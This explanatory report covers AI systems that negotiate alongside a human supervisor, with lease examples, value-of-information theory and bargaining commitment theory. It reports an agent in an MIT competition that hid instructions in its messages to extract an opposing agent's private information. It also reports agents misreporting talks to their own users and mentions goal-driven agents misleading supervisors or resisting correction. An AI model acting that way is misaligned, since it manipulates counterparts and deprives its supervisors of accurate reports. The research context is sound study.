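# Human-in-the-loop negotiation with AI assistants: can a supervisor give useful feedback while the bargaining is under way?

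## How a person and an AI system can share one side of a negotiation

In human-in-the-loop negotiation, a person and an AI system bargain together on the same side. The AI system suggests offers, criticises the person's drafts or sends offers itself, and the person informs, corrects or overrules it during the talks. The supervisor is the person the system negotiates for, and the counterpart is the other party, whether human or machine. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). It is much less clear whether a supervisor can add anything once such bargaining has begun.

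People used computers to help them negotiate well before they used language models. The negotiation support systems of the 1980s and early 1990s gave people structured ways to communicate and analyse their decisions, and *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) credits these systems with better group outcomes. The Program on Negotiation, a consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts, held conferences on the subject in 1994 and 2020, according to ROC HCI's *Role of AI in reshaping the field of negotiation*. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces programs that bargain in dialogue from early reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error against a score) in 2005 to agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

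### An office lease

Suppose a small architecture practice wants to rent a floor of an office building. Over two weeks, its director and an AI system negotiate with the landlord by message over the yearly rent, the length of the lease and a break clause that would let the practice leave after the third year. The figures below are illustrative.

If the talks fail, the practice will take a worse office across town. That office is its fallback, meaning what a party gets without a deal. The director reckons she would pay up to £100,000 a year for a plain five-year lease here before choosing the other office. The landlord's fallback is another applicant, who has offered £84,000 on the same terms. Any rent between the two figures leaves both sides better off than no deal. The £16,000 difference is the surplus, the total the parties gain from a deal compared with their fallbacks. If they negotiate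 only the rent, the surplus is fixed, so anything the practice saves comes out of the landlord's share.

The other two issues change the arithmetic. One client brings in 40% of the practice's income, and the director has reason to think that this client may leave, so a break clause is worth £9,000 a year to her. It costs the landlord only £3,000, because the building lets easily. The landlord, for his part, is refinancing the building and would value a seven-year lease over a five-year one at £5,000 a year. With a break clause in hand, the longer term costs the practice only £2,000. (Without one, she would refuse seven years outright.)

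| Package | Yearly rent | Practice's gain | Landlord's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, no break clause | £92,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| Five years, break clause | £98,000 | £11,000 | £11,000 | £22,000 |
| Seven years, break clause | £95,000 | £12,000 | £13,000 | £25,000 |

Splitting the difference on rent alone looks fair but leaves £9,000 a year that neither side gets. The seven-year package is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change can make one party better off without making the other worse off, because only the rent is left to adjust. The five-year package without a break clause is not Pareto-efficient, because both sides would do better with either of the other packages.

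Negotiation researchers call splitting a fixed sum distributive bargaining and trading one issue against another integrative bargaining. Zhan and colleagues sort the standard test sets for negotiation programs into these two types, with price haggling as distributive and job interviews as integrative. They explain that people do badly at integrative bargaining because many treat a negotiation as a contest and don't want to ask what the other party cares about or reveal what they care about themselves. In the lease, the shaky client and the refinancing both stay hidden unless somebody brings them up.

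Before the talks open, the director gives the AI system a mandate, which sets out its goals and limits. Her mandate is to pay no more than £96,000, sign for at most five years and get a break clause if possible. This is sensible, but it rules out the best package in the table, which she would happily accept if someone proposed it. She could not have foreseen this because she did not know about the refinancing when she wrote the mandate.

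"Mandate" is also a legal term. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* explains that in French civil law a mandate is a power to act in another person's name, and that the holder cannot act outside its terms. An AI agent is not a person, though, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conceded in April 2026 that no legal framework yet exists for AI systems that buy and sell on someone's behalf. The company has looked at having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. A signed mandate would establish what the director authorised, but it would not help with the seven-year lease.

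### Who proposes and who decides

Zhu and colleagues compared three divisions of work in a bargaining experiment, which they distinguish by who makes the first move and who has the last word. An advisor proposes a move, and the person accepts, edits or rejects it. For example, the AI system drafts "£94,000 with a break clause after year three", and a director negotiating a lease decides whether to send it. With a coach, the director writes the offer, and before she sends it the coach comments that she is conceding on rent without having asked about the length of the lease. A delegate itself sends the offer, and the director watches.

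The idea of grading such arrangements comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, especially when an operator supervises a partly autonomous machine instead of steering every movement. Its scale of automation has ten levels, and at the lowest the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests one course of action, carries it out if the person approves, and carries it out unless the person objects within a set time. At the top level, it acts without regard to the person. An advisor is around the middle of this scale and a delegate is towards the top.

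*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and lets each stage have its own level of automation. The lease system could read every comparable listing and every message from the landlord without any help, while the director kept the choice of offer entirely to herself. A negotiation therefore has no single level of automation, and two products both called advisors may leave the supervisor with very different jobs.

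The coach fits Sheridan and Verplank's scale poorly because the middle levels assume that the computer proposes and the person checks. A coach reverses those roles, which changes what can go wrong. A director with an advisor may approve a bad offer without enough scrutiny, while a director with a coach may never think of the seven-year package, leaving the coach to comment only on variations of a mediocre idea.

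In practice the roles also overlap. If the director tells the AI system to settle anything below £93,000 itself and to ask her about anything above, it acts as a delegate below that price and as an advisor above it. Zhu and colleagues suggest another mixture, delegation with a veto window, in which the agent's move goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. This arrangement is one of the 1978 levels of automation.

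*Making Sense of Negotiation and AI* instead divides the field into assistance, semi-automation and automation. The negotiation scholars Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch classify AI systems by their position at the table, according to MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*. The system can sit in front of the person as an agent, beside the person as a coach, behind the negotiators in support of their team, or between the parties as a mediator. The agent corresponds to the delegate. The mediator is outside the scope of this section because it serves both parties and so has no single supervisor.

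### What the supervisor can say, and when

The feedback channel is everything the supervisor can tell the AI system during the negotiation. Channels differ in speed, volume and accuracy, and can range from a phone notification with yes and no buttons to a half-hour conversation about what the practice will need in 2030.

The director might report a preference, for instance that a break clause is worth £9,000 a year to her. When the system asks for such a figure, that is called preference elicitation. She might pass on a fact, perhaps that the client gave notice this morning or that the floor above has been empty since spring. She might set or lift a limit, for instance by telling the system that her partners have now agreed to seven years. She might also approve or reject a draft, or rate a move the system has already made, with a remark such as "you gave way on rent too quickly yesterday".

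These kinds of feedback carry very different amounts of information. Rejecting "£95,000, seven years, break clause" protects the director from that one offer but doesn't show which of the three terms she disliked, so the system may change the rent when the problem was the length of the lease. A stated preference applies to every later offer, but it helps only if it is accurate, and few people know in advance how much a break clause is worth to them. A fact can be more useful than either, or useless if the system could have found it anyway. A rating comes too late to change the move it concerns, but it can still improve a later offer or the next lease.

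Feedback before the talks goes into the mandate, when the director has time to think and nothing has been conceded. Feedback after the talks can only help future negotiations. Feedback during the talks can respond to what they reveal in time to affect the outcome. Nobody had a reason to ask the director about seven years until the landlord mentioned his refinancing on the sixth day. But some moves are hard to take back by then. If the landlord has already received an offer of £94,000, he will remember it even if the director regrets it.

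During a negotiation, the AI system also has only part of the dialogue to work from. Zhan and colleagues note that methods for estimating a negotiator's preferences usually need the whole dialogue, and that accurate estimates are much harder to make from part of it. A director who has met the landlord twice may be able to supply the missing information in one sentence.

Anthropic is considering how often its agents should seek human guidance during a negotiation, according to a Financial Times report cited in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* An agent that asks about every message saves its user no work, but without any guidance it could agree to a five-year contract when seven years would have been better.

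### The case for pairing, and the doubt

Proponents of pairing people with AI start from what people find hard. Zhan and colleagues point out that negotiators tend to be overoptimistic and process information less well once they are emotionally engaged. The number of options is also a problem. Twenty possible rents, ten lease lengths and five break dates make a thousand packages, which a computer can compare instantly but a director cannot. Forbes India's *The Power Of AI To Shape Negotiations* emphasizes this ability to handle many issues at once and find the trade-offs among them. The article adds that software feels neither fear nor a wish for revenge, so it can keep to a sound strategy such as tit-for-tat (open cooperatively, answer a hostile move in kind, then forgive). It also says that software leaves a record of what happened, which most negotiations today do not.

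The article relies more on argument than on measurement, and it concedes that current AI advice can be generic and based on wrong information. One of its stronger claims, made in a version in INSEAD Knowledge, is that AI can resist manipulation. An MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents casts doubt on this. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that pushed the opposing agent to give up private information. A person reading the same messages would probably have found them odd.

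The supervisor contributes preferences that nobody else knows. A search over a thousand packages is only as good as the values attached to them, and the £9,000 for the break clause comes from the director's judgment of one client, which isn't recorded in the correspondence. She also has the authority to bind the practice, and she answers to her partners if the lease turns out badly. Her third contribution is context. USC ICT's *Are AI Negotiators Effective?* raises the question of whether a machine can pick up hesitation, old grievances or an implicit signal, and recommends that AI supply analytical precision while human negotiators supply what it calls contextual intelligence. This division seems natural, though it assumes that the context reaches the machine in time and in usable form.

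That assumption has long been doubted. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Parasuraman and colleagues listed complacency, loss of skill, mental workload and the operator's grasp of the situation among the things a designer has to watch. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved and so better aware of what the system is doing. An advisor is one such level, but whether it keeps a lease negotiator alert or merely gives her forty drafts to click through is an empirical question.

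The director may be too slow to respond. The AI system can answer the landlord within seconds, but she is on a building site until four, and the other applicant may have signed by then. Time is not always so short. National Law Review's *Tips For Working with Counterparties using AI Tools in Contract Negotiations* (2026) warns that AI may slow contract talks down, because language models produce so much text for people to read. But a supervisor with more time and three times as much to read may be no better informed when the request for approval arrives.

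She may also be too easily led. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong, and a fluent draft with a confident reason makes this more likely. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make small errors. A director could show both tendencies in one afternoon, approving an overpriced rent because the draft cites market data and then striking out the seven-year term because it feels wrong. Zhu and colleagues use the term "human filter" for the loss or change that results when people edit, skip or overrule an AI system's proposals. This filter can remove bad offers as well as good ones.

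Results from other fields do not show how these forces balance. Zhu and colleagues observe that nearly all the experimental evidence on people working with AI comes from one person and one system on a task such as medical diagnosis or credit assessment, where there is a correct answer and the outcome depends only on that person and that system. In a lease negotiation, there is no correct answer to check the director's decision against, and the landlord changes his next offer in response to what she and the machine send him.

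## Theory: when a question to the supervisor is worth asking

An AI system that negotiates for someone can often find out what she wants by asking her. But each question takes up her attention and may delay the talks, so the system needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the standard method in 1961. They measured the value of information by how much better a person can expect to choose once she has it. A question has no value if none of the possible answers would change the choice.

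### Two leases and one question

Suppose the architecture practice's AI system has two lease offers and must accept one. The values here are illustrative and run from 0 (worthless) to 1 (ideal). Lease B is worth 0.55 to the director. Lease A is for an open-plan floor, which is worth 0.8 to her if she likes working that way and 0.4 if she doesn't. The system has no information about her preference, so it treats the two cases as equally likely.

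If the system chooses now, it takes lease A, because the average of 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.60, which beats lease B's 0.55. If it asks first, then half the time the director says she likes open-plan offices, and the system signs lease A for 0.8. The other half of the time it signs lease B for 0.55. The average is 0.675, so the question is worth up to 0.075. If the time and irritation of answering would outweigh that gain for the director, the system shouldn't ask.

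Asking helps only if she dislikes open-plan offices, because the system then signs lease B, worth 0.55, instead of lease A, worth 0.4. If lease B were worth only 0.35, the system would sign lease A whatever she said, so asking would be pointless even though its uncertainty about her tastes would be the same.

Now suppose that the landlords may withdraw both offers while the director is on a building site, leaving her with a fallback worth 0.3. Asking her then yields 0.675 if the offers are still open and 0.3 if they aren't. With a 20% chance of withdrawal, the average is 0.60, the same as without asking.

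The director may also be wrong about herself. She has never worked in an open-plan office, so her answer is a guess. Let *q* be the probability that it is right. If she says she would dislike an open-plan office, lease A is worth 0.8 − 0.4*q* on average, and the system should switch to lease B only if this is below 0.55, which requires *q* to be above 62.5%. Otherwise, the system should sign lease A whatever she says, so her answer has no value.

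| Case | Average result | Worth of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Choose now | 0.600 | – |
| Ask: answer always right, no lapse | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| Ask: always right, 10% chance of lapse | 0.638 | 0.038 |
| Ask: always right, 20% chance of lapse | 0.600 | 0 |
| Ask: right 80% of the time, no lapse | 0.635 | 0.035 |
| Ask: right 62.5% of the time, no lapse | 0.600 | 0 |
| Ask: right 80% of the time, 10% chance of lapse | 0.602 | 0.002 |

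The last row is probably the most realistic. The supervisor is right four times out of five and the risk of losing the offers is only one in ten, but together the supervisor's errors and that risk remove nearly all the value of asking.

### The general rule

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, apply the same reasoning to a negotiation in which the other side can refuse. Their rule for a question *q* with cost *c*(*q*) is:

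net value of *q* = (expected utility of the best plan after the answer) − (expected utility of the best plan now) − *c*(*q*)

The agent averages the first term over the supervisor's possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. It asks the question with the highest net value, if that value is above zero.

The main difference from the lease example is that a negotiator chooses a plan, because it can't simply pick an outcome. A plan is a sequence of offers, made one at a time until the counterpart accepts one or time runs out. If a plan has two offers, worth u₁ and u₂ to the supervisor, and the counterpart accepts the first with probability α₁ and the second, if it is made, with probability α₂, then the plan's expected utility is α₁u₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂u₂. Since the agent is also unsure of the *u*'s, it uses their averages.

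Checking every possible sequence of offers for every possible answer would take too long, but Baarslag and Kaisers prove that a shortcut gives the same result. The agent builds its plan one offer at a time, each time adding the offer that raises expected utility most, and orders the offers from most to least valuable to the supervisor. It does this once with what it knows now and once for each possible answer to each question, then compares the expected utilities.

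Their worked example is a household with a solar battery, whose agent trades energy with a neighbour. The agent can offer some battery capacity now, whose value to the owner is known, or some energy in fifteen minutes, whose value to her could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. It may ask her whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75. Suppose the immediate deal is worth 0.7. Without an answer, the agent offers the later deal first, because its average value is 0.75. If the owner says no, that average drops to 0.625 and the agent reverses the order. Their formula puts the value of the question at 0.0375 if the neighbour is certain to accept either offer, and at about 0.009 if the neighbour is as likely to refuse each offer as to accept it. So the value of a question about the owner's preferences depends heavily on how likely the neighbour is to accept. If the immediate deal is worth less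 than 0.625, the agent offers the later deal first whatever she says, so it should not ask.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the rule on three scenarios from a 2012 competition for negotiating programs: buying a laptop, booking a flight and dividing a fixed sum. The agent started with no knowledge of its simulated user's preferences and had ten rounds to reach a deal. It could ask whether an outcome was worth more than 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The researchers compared this agent with one that asked nothing and with a family of agents that always chose the question whose answer was hardest to predict, which is the quickest way to learn the user's preferences accurately.

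The value-of-information agent did better than the accuracy-seeking agents whatever the penalty for asking a question. It also did significantly better than the silent agent as long as the penalty was below 6% of the best attainable result. Above that, relying on the agent's existing assumptions worked best. The comparison with the accuracy-seeking agents is more instructive, because it shows that an agent can learn a great deal about its user and still waste her time. For example, knowing in detail how the director feels about ten-year leases is no use if the landlord will never offer one.

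### Which offer to ask about first

The rule evaluates one question at a time. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, had already solved a version of the problem that covers a series of questions. They treat it as a case of "Pandora's problem", which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. In that problem, a person faces closed boxes with unknown prizes, pays a fee to open each one, and may keep the best prize she has found. In a negotiation, each box is a possible deal, and opening it means asking the supervisor exactly what that deal is worth to her.

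Weitzman gave each box an index. Imagine that the person already holds a sure prize *z*. If *z* is small, opening the box is worth the fee, and if *z* is large, it isn't. The index is the value of *z* at which she is indifferent, so it solves

E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)] = *c*

where *x* is the unknown prize and *c* is the fee. A box with a wide range of possible prizes has a higher index than a safe box with the same average, because she can keep a good surprise and ignore a bad one.

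The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. For each possible deal, it combines the likely value to the supervisor with the chance that the counterpart will accept. If the counterpart refuses, the agent counts what it expects to get from the rest of the talks.
2. It works out the index of every deal it has not yet asked about.
3. If the highest index is above the value of the best deal it already knows, it asks the supervisor about the deal with that index, and then compares again.
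4. Otherwise it stops asking and sends or accepts the best deal it knows.

Baarslag and Gerding illustrate this with an agent that is buying software for a user called Alice. The supplier has offered two packages, one worth anything from 0 to 1 to her and the other between 0.4 and 0.6. A third package is worth between 0.8 and 0.9, but the supplier has only a 50% chance of accepting it. Ending without a deal is worth 0.2, the talks are about to end, and each question to Alice subtracts 0.2 from the result. The indices are about 0.37 for the first package, 0.30 for the second and 0.325 for the third, so the agent should ask about the risky first package. If Alice values it at more than 0.325, the agent accepts it. If not, the agent asks about the third package and proposes it. This order yields about 0.353 on average after the deductions for questions, compared with 0.325 for starting with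 the third package.

Baarslag and Gerding allow the agent to send or accept only deals that it has asked about, because an unknown deal might be worse than no deal. That restriction makes sense for the first package in the example, but the second and third are worth at least 0.4 to Alice, and no deal is worth 0.2. An agent that was free to propose the third package without asking would expect 0.525 (half of 0.85, plus half of 0.2), compared with 0.353 under the 2015 rule. By the later formula of Baarslag and Kaisers, even the question about the risky package would add only about 0.11 to that 0.525, and asking it would subtract 0.2, so the agent should ask nothing. The 2015 rule is optimal for an agent that needs permission for every deal it signs, but in this example needing permission lowers the expected value by about 0.17.

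The simulations covered 200 random scenarios, each with ten possible deals and a fallback worth 0.25. When a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7, the rule beat all the alternatives: asking at random, asking about everything, and two versions of asking about the deal with the highest expected value. When questions were free, it did as well as asking about everything. Once a question cost about 0.65, the best course was to ask nothing and take the fallback, because the agent could not sign a deal it had not asked about.

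Neither set of simulations involved a human supervisor. The programs that played the users answered correctly every time. The agents also had the right odds for what their counterparts would accept, because the researchers generated the counterparts' behaviour from those same odds. The results are good evidence that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show how often the assumptions hold.

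### Later versions

Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, let the agent choose any threshold for its question instead of picking from a fixed list. They also prove that a question has zero value if neither a yes nor a no would move a deal to a different place in the agent's plan. On ten competition scenarios, with between 11 and 1,001 possible deals, their method did slightly better than its predecessors, but its advantage over the closest one was statistically significant only when a question cost less than 0.035. In randomly generated scenarios, the value-of-information methods generally needed over a thousand times as much computing time per deal as the Pandora rule.

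Mohammad and Nakadai acknowledge that their method implicitly assumes that the counterpart never walks away. This is the lapse problem from the lease example, and it matters most for the highest-stakes questions, because a supervisor wants to think those over. One partial solution is for the agent to keep negotiating while she thinks. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes agents in a 2020 competition that ran two processes in parallel, one that put questions to the user and one that negotiated. This lowers the risk that the other side gives up, but the agent has to make its next moves without her answer.

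Valuing questions one at a time can also miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose that lease A is worth 0.9 to the practice unless it both loses its biggest client and fails to find a subtenant, in which case it is worth 0.3. Each misfortune has a 50% chance, independently of the other, and lease B is still worth 0.55. If the director says only that the client is leaving, lease A is still worth 0.6 on average, so the system signs it anyway. It does the same if it learns only that there will be no subtenant. Each question is therefore worth nothing by itself, and a system that looks only one question ahead will ask neither. But asking both is worth 0.0625 on average, because a quarter of the time the system would learn that it should take lease B instead. Baarslag and Kaisers point out that a system can look several questions ahead with more computation, but that a complete solution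 is generally infeasible.

The agent can also ask its questions before the talks begin, when no offer can lapse. Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2023), in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, look for the questions that determine how much each issue matters to the supervisor. Their method asks her to compare packages rather than give numbers. In the lease, the agent would first ask the director whether she prefers a package with her ideal rent or one with her ideal break clause, each with the worst terms on everything else. It would then add her ideal terms on the next issue to the package she rejected and ask again. Each answer rules out half of the remaining possible weightings, so two questions about three issues leave a quarter of them. In their simulations with three to eight issues, choosing questions at random but skipping redundant ones left at least as much uncertainty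 as this method in roughly 75% to 90% of cases.

This is an efficient way to write a mandate, but it measures success by how much the agent learns, the standard that did worse in Baarslag and Kaisers's experiment. Before the talks the agent has little choice but to use that standard, because it doesn't yet know which issues the landlord will be flexible on.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models apply the formula, estimating for themselves how likely each answer was and how much it would help. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, none of which involved a bargaining counterpart. Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In their detailed results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method stopped working as the penalty for each question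 rose. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. The formula recommends a question only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty, so the model must have overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. An agent that overestimates the value of its questions will ask its supervisor too many, especially when she has the least time to answer.

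### One result after many moves

Besides answering questions about what she wants, the supervisor can judge what the agent does. Suppose the practice and the landlord exchange forty messages and settle on £95,000 for seven years with a break clause. The director is pleased, but neither she nor the system can tell which messages led to the result. It may have been a firm opening offer or a friendly question on day four. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

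Reinforcement learning usually relies on repetition to work out which moves helped. An agent plays thousands of negotiations, each scored at the end, and moves that tend to appear in good negotiations gradually stand out from moves that don't. A supervisor with one lease to sign can't rely on repetition, but she can comment on each message as it goes out, and several methods learn from such comments.

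In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described TAMER, their method for training an agent from human ratings. A person watches the agent and rates its moves as good or bad. The agent learns to predict how she would rate any move in any situation, and it makes the move with the highest predicted rating. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER does not add up the ratings the agent expects to collect later, because Knox and Stone reasoned that a human trainer already considers the future when she calls a move good. This removes almost all of the credit assignment problem, since every move gets its own score. A small timing problem remains in fast games such as Tetris, where a rating arrives a moment after the move it refers to, so TAMER spreads each rating over the last few moves according to how quickly people tend to react.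 In a negotiation by message, the director could avoid this by attaching her rating to the message.

COACH, by MacGlashan and colleagues in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), starts from an observation about how people give ratings. They tend to judge a move against what the agent normally does. Suppose the system has been giving way by £2,000 in each message and now gives way by £1,000. The director says "better". A week later, when £1,000 has become the habit, the same concession gets no comment. TAMER would read the fading praise as a sign that the move had become worse. MacGlashan and colleagues treat a rating as an estimate of what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of a move:

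advantage = (expected result if the agent makes this move and then carries on as usual) − (expected result if it just carries on as usual)

On this reading, silence means the agent should keep doing what it is doing. COACH makes a move more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one. It can also keep a fading record of recent moves, so that a rating also changes the likelihood of the moves that led up to it. MacGlashan and colleagues used the method to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

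Paul Christiano took the idea further in *Approval-directed agents* (2014). His proposed agent has no goal of its own, but estimates how highly its supervisor would rate each action if she considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. His argument is mainly about safety. An agent with a badly written goal may pursue it long after its supervisor would have stopped, and may have a reason to mislead her or resist correction. An approval-directed agent would do these things only if it expected her to approve of them. In the lease example, a system with the goal of a low rent might invent a rival offer to frighten the landlord, but one guided by the director's considered approval would not, assuming she would disapprove of lying.

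All of these methods depend on the person's foresight. Suppose that on day four the system raises its offer by £1,000 and asks the landlord what he wants from the length of the lease. The director sees £1,000 given away and marks the message down. On day six, the landlord mentions his refinancing, which leads to the seven-year package, worth £4,000 a year more to the practice than the plain lease. A TAMER agent would learn from her rating to avoid such messages, and the good result would never correct this, because the agent chooses its moves only by predicted ratings. With COACH, the director could praise the final deal, but only a little of the praise would reach the earlier message. If the record keeps 80% of its strength from one move to the next, a move ten messages back receives about 11% of the rating.

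More ratings don't solve this if the director consistently dislikes concessions that lead to a better deal later, because the agent will learn the same wrong lesson from every rating. They would help if she were merely careless, since her mistakes would cancel out over a few hundred messages. To rate the message correctly, she would have had to predict the landlord's reply, which is much harder than saying whether she likes open-plan offices.

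Christiano answers that the agent should predict her judgment after long reflection, not her first reaction, and that she could use AI systems to help her reflect. Given a day and a good analyst, the director might well see the point of spending £1,000 to find out what the landlord wants. But an agent that learns mostly from her quick reactions will mostly predict quick reactions, and her analyst would have the same trouble predicting the landlord. The agent could also combine ratings with the final score, as Knox and Stone did in later work. This helps where there are many negotiations to learn from, so it suits a supermarket chain with thousands of suppliers better than an architecture practice with one lease.

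### What the models take for granted

Every model of questions in this section assumes that the supervisor has settled preferences and reports them truthfully. Baarslag and Gerding go furthest, treating a value as certain once the user has stated it. Suppose instead that, in the lease example, the director's answer about open-plan offices is no better than a coin toss. A system that knows this will ignore her answer and get 0.60, but one that trusts it will get 0.575, so it would have done better not to ask, even if the question was free. An agent can allow for unreliable answers, but it needs to know how unreliable they are, and the supervisor may not know that herself.

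The models also assume that the agent is honest with its supervisor. She usually sees the talks only through the agent's reports, so a false report can spoil a truthful answer. If the system tells the director that the landlord has refused any break clause, she will say sensible things about a lease without one. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested how language models behave in this position. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games, in which another language model played the user. The agents misreported the talks to their own user in about 13% of the negotiations that had one. In one case, an agent urged its user to accept because the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The rate varied enormously, from 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. (A model from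 the GPT-5.6 family also judged which reports were false, so the comparison between companies deserves some caution.)

Agents can also distort information when they pass it to the other side. Pan and colleagues found that agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations with a user, compared with 3% of those without one. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

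Even an honest agent may not know how to use the supervisor's answer. A question is valuable only if the answer leads to a better plan, and the formula assumes that the agent will find that plan. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. In simulated car purchases with ten issues to settle, language models that correctly modelled the other side's preferences did not reliably gain a bargaining advantage from this knowledge. An agent may make better use of its own supervisor's preferences, but it still has to turn them into a sequence of offers.

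The payouts in the experiment by Pan and colleagues don't fit the theory either. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one, even though the agents without a user received the user's preferences in full at the start and the others had to ask. By the formula, an agent that already knows its user's preferences gains nothing from asking about them, so having a user should have made no difference or slowed things down. The gain was 7.0% when the user took part only in an opening consultation, and it disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

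The gains were largest, at 36% and 26%, in two games in which the parties haggled over a single sum. There was no significant gain in the two games in which the parties divided several kinds of goods that each side valued differently, though knowledge of preferences should matter most there. So the simulated users were probably providing something other than information about their preferences. They may have given useful advice on how to bargain, though agents gained almost 10% even when the same model played both user and agent. Pan and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. The users also had to consent before any deal became final, which may itself have changed how the agents bargained.

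## Theory: how a supervisor who can step in changes the bargaining itself

The models of when to ask a question assume that the counterpart accepts an offer with some probability, regardless of who is behind it. A real landlord would also consider who he is dealing with. If he knows that the practice's AI system can ask the director for a better figure, he has a reason to refuse the current one. The supervisor's presence can therefore change the talks, possibly to her disadvantage, even if she never sends the system a message.

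### Tied hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he insists that he won't pay more, because the seller knows he would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or find another buyer.

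Using an agent can have the same effect as the bet. Schelling imagines a buyer whose board of directors has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. This works only if the instructions are very hard to change and the seller can see that.

To take simpler numbers than the lease, suppose a tenant and a landlord have 100 to divide. Without a deal, the tenant gets 20 and the landlord gets 30, so the surplus is 50, and splitting it equally gives the tenant 45 and the landlord 55. Now suppose the tenant sends a delegate that cannot accept less than 60, and the landlord knows this. The landlord must choose between 40 and his fallback of 30, so he should take the 40.

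| Situation | Tenant | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 20 | 30 |
| Equal split of the surplus | 45 | 55 |
| Tenant's delegate cannot accept less than 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Same limit, but the supervisor can relax it after a refusal | 45 | 55 |
| Neither side's delegate can accept less than 60 | 20 | 30 |

The last row shows the obvious danger. Schelling describes two parties who bargain by letter. If each signs a binding demand before the other's arrives, both are stuck and there is no sale. The tenant can also get stuck by misjudging the landlord. If another applicant has raised the landlord's fallback to 45, he will reject an offer of 40.

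The landlord may also refuse out of anger. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested something close to this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), where one person proposed a division of ten points and another could reject it, leaving both with nothing. When the proposer kept 8 and offered 2, 44% of responders rejected the offer if the proposer could have split the points evenly, but only 18% did if the proposer had no other option. The landlord's 10 out of a surplus of 50 is the same 20% share. If landlords refused at those rates, a tenant who demanded 60 would get about 53 on average when the landlord thought she had no choice. She would get about 42 when he thought she could have been fairer, which is less than she would get from an equal split. But in the experiment the researchers had limited the proposer's options, and a landlord who knows that the tenant limited her own may be less forgiving.

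### When the supervisor can relax the limit

Suppose the tenant can change her delegate's limit at any time. The landlord refuses 40. The tenant then has to choose between her fallback of 20 and telling the delegate to accept 45, and she will choose 45. The landlord can work this out in advance, so he refuses, and the limit of 60 gains her nothing. The limit would be credible only if she lost more than 25 by relaxing it, as Schelling's buyer would lose his $5,000.

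In practice a supervisor is neither always reachable nor never reachable. Let *r* be the probability, as the landlord sees it, that the delegate can reach her after a refusal. If it can, they split the surplus equally and he gets 55. If it can't, the talks end and he gets 30. Refusing is therefore worth 30 + 25*r* to him, and the most that the delegate can successfully demand is

70 − 25*r*

The AI delegate can hold out for 60 only if the other party thinks the chance of reaching its supervisor is below 40%. If he thinks the chance is 80%, the delegate can get no more than 50. A director who is on a building site until four may miss a good question from her AI system, but her absence also makes the system's limits more believable. Schelling noticed the same thing about letters and messengers, that being out of reach can be an advantage if the other side knows about it.

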